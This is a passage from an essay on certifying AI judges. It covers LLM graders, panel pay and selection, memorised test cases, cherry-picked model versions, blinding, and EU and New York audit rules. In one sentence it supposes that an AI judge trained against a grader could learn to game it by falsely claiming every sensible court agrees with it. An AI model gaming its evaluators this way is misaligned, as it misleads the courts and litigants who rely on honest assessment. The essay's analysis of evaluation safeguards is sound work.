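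The percentages are high partly because the researchers picked items on which the models were likely to be unsure. A grader in a contest also doesn't have to argue with anyone. It can read each opinion once and give its verdict. Still, an AI judge trained to satisfy such a grader might learn to write that every sensible court agrees with it, which is a similar tactic. The study also found that verdicts were most likely to change when the models had been divided from the start, so organisers could easily identify those opinions and send them to people.

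On this evidence, LLM graders are useful for checking citations and flagging opinions that need a closer look. They shouldn't supply the verdicts that decide whether a court adopts an AI judge, because a developer can consult a grader millions of times during training, and Goodhart's law would then apply much more strongly than to a panel that meets every three years.

### Paying and choosing the panel

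Volokh expects the developer of a brief-writing AI to pay for its testing. An impartial organisation would run the test, perhaps with retired judges paid a flat fee in advance. A flat fee removes the immediate reward for a favourable verdict, but the organisation still has a reason to pass programs, since developers will soon stop hiring an organisation that fails every one.

A court system could avoid this by charging every developer the same entry fee and drawing the evaluators by lot from a public list. Evaluators would declare any shares or consulting work and agree not to work for a contestant for some years afterwards. One compromised evaluator can matter a good deal on a panel of ten. If she accepts every opinion by one AI and the other nine evaluators accept 75%, the AI's score rises from 75% to 77.5%, half the increase it needs to reach 80%.

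### Leaked cases and discarded trial runs

An AI may have memorised the answers to test cases in its training data. Raina and colleagues found in early experiments that models had memorised well-known cases, so they used only judgments published from April 2025 onwards, but about half of these could still have been in GPT-5.4's training data, which ran to the end of August. Woo and colleagues checked for the same problem with 168 briefs from February 2025 or later, after the models' training had ended. Average marks fell by only 0.7% on one task and 4.5% on the other, so memorisation probably explains little of the models' success.

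In a contest between judges, the developer should hand over the finished program before the organisers choose the cases. The organisers could use disputes that settled before judgment, or pay lawyers to invent realistic files, so that no decision exists for the program to find. They would also have to replace the program's internet access with a fixed copy of the legal database.

Secret cases don't help if a developer can enter many versions of its program and report only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, describes this problem at Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous answers from two AI models and votes for the better one. Some companies could test several versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the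 analysis, but the statistical problem exists wherever contestants can choose which scores to publish.

The effect can be large in a small contest. Suppose a developer enters 27 versions of an AI judge, each of which persuades evaluators 75% of the time in the long run. If each version receives 100 independent ratings, the best score would average about 84%, purely by luck. That version would appear to beat human judges who persuade 80% of the time.

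Organisers should therefore register every entry in advance, publish every score and retest the winner on new cases, where a lucky score wouldn't carry over. They can't stop a developer from hiring retired judges for private rehearsals. Such rehearsals let the developer adjust its program to the tastes of people like the evaluators, though they don't produce lucky scores in the official contest.

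### When evaluators can tell which opinion is the AI's

Removing the author's name does little to hide which opinions an AI wrote if they have a recognisable style. Volokh expects some readers to find an opinion less persuasive once they know that an AI wrote it. An audience member at Yale suggested to him that the public might instead trust AI judges too much because they seem objective. Either reaction would distort the score. A dishonest evaluator could also agree with a developer to look out for an unusual phrase that identifies the AI's opinions.

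To test the blinding, organisers could ask evaluators to pick the AI's opinion from each set of eleven. Someone guessing at random would be right about 9% of the time. If evaluators are right 60% of the time, the contest isn't blind, and the organisers need to know how much recognising the AI's opinion affects the verdicts. They could measure that in a separate trial by giving the same opinion to two groups of lawyers and telling only one group that an AI wrote it.

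An editor could put every opinion into the same house style, but this might remove some of what made an opinion clear or convincing. It would be safer to set rules before the contest begins, and only for headings, citation format and length. The human judges would have to follow the same rules, even if they normally write differently.

### Keeping people who are able to evaluate

If AI judges succeed, there may eventually be no retired human judges to evaluate them. Volokh foresees this and expects some scholars and activists would still know the legal system well enough to take their place. But they would lack the practice in resisting persuasion that he values in retired judges.

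The contest would also lose its human contestants. A retest could then only compare programs with one another, and the winner might still do worse than human judges once did. Old human opinions would be a poor substitute for new ones, because the law changes and new programs would probably have trained on those opinions.

Courts could prevent both problems by permanently assigning a random share of cases to human judges. In a court with 10,000 cases a year, one case in twenty would produce 500 human decisions. That is more than the 403 opinions per side in the third row of the table, but the judges would have to write full opinions in most of those cases to reach that number. Litigants assigned to human judges might wait longer for a ruling, and some would object to having a human judge, as others would object to an AI.

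### Who certifies judicial AI now

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes as high-risk any AI system meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar systems for resolving disputes outside court. But Article 43 lets providers of these systems assess them without an outside body, though the European Commission can later require outside assessment. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but not a comparison with human judges.

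One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, says that final decisions must remain with humans. Self-assessment is easier to defend for a tool that only assists a judge than for an AI that decides alone. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

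The Act sensibly requires a new assessment whenever someone substantially modifies the system. Volokh chose three years because people replace their computers about that often, but developers now change their models much faster. OpenAI withdrew o3 while Dahl and Martínez were still using it in their experiment. A pass in the persuasion test should therefore apply only to the exact version tested, and the court would need the right to keep running that version until a new one passes.

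New York City has a stricter rule about who may evaluate hiring software. Local Law 144 (2021) requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for bias each year. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. A court could apply the same exclusions to evaluators. But the New York rules let the company that needs the audit choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.
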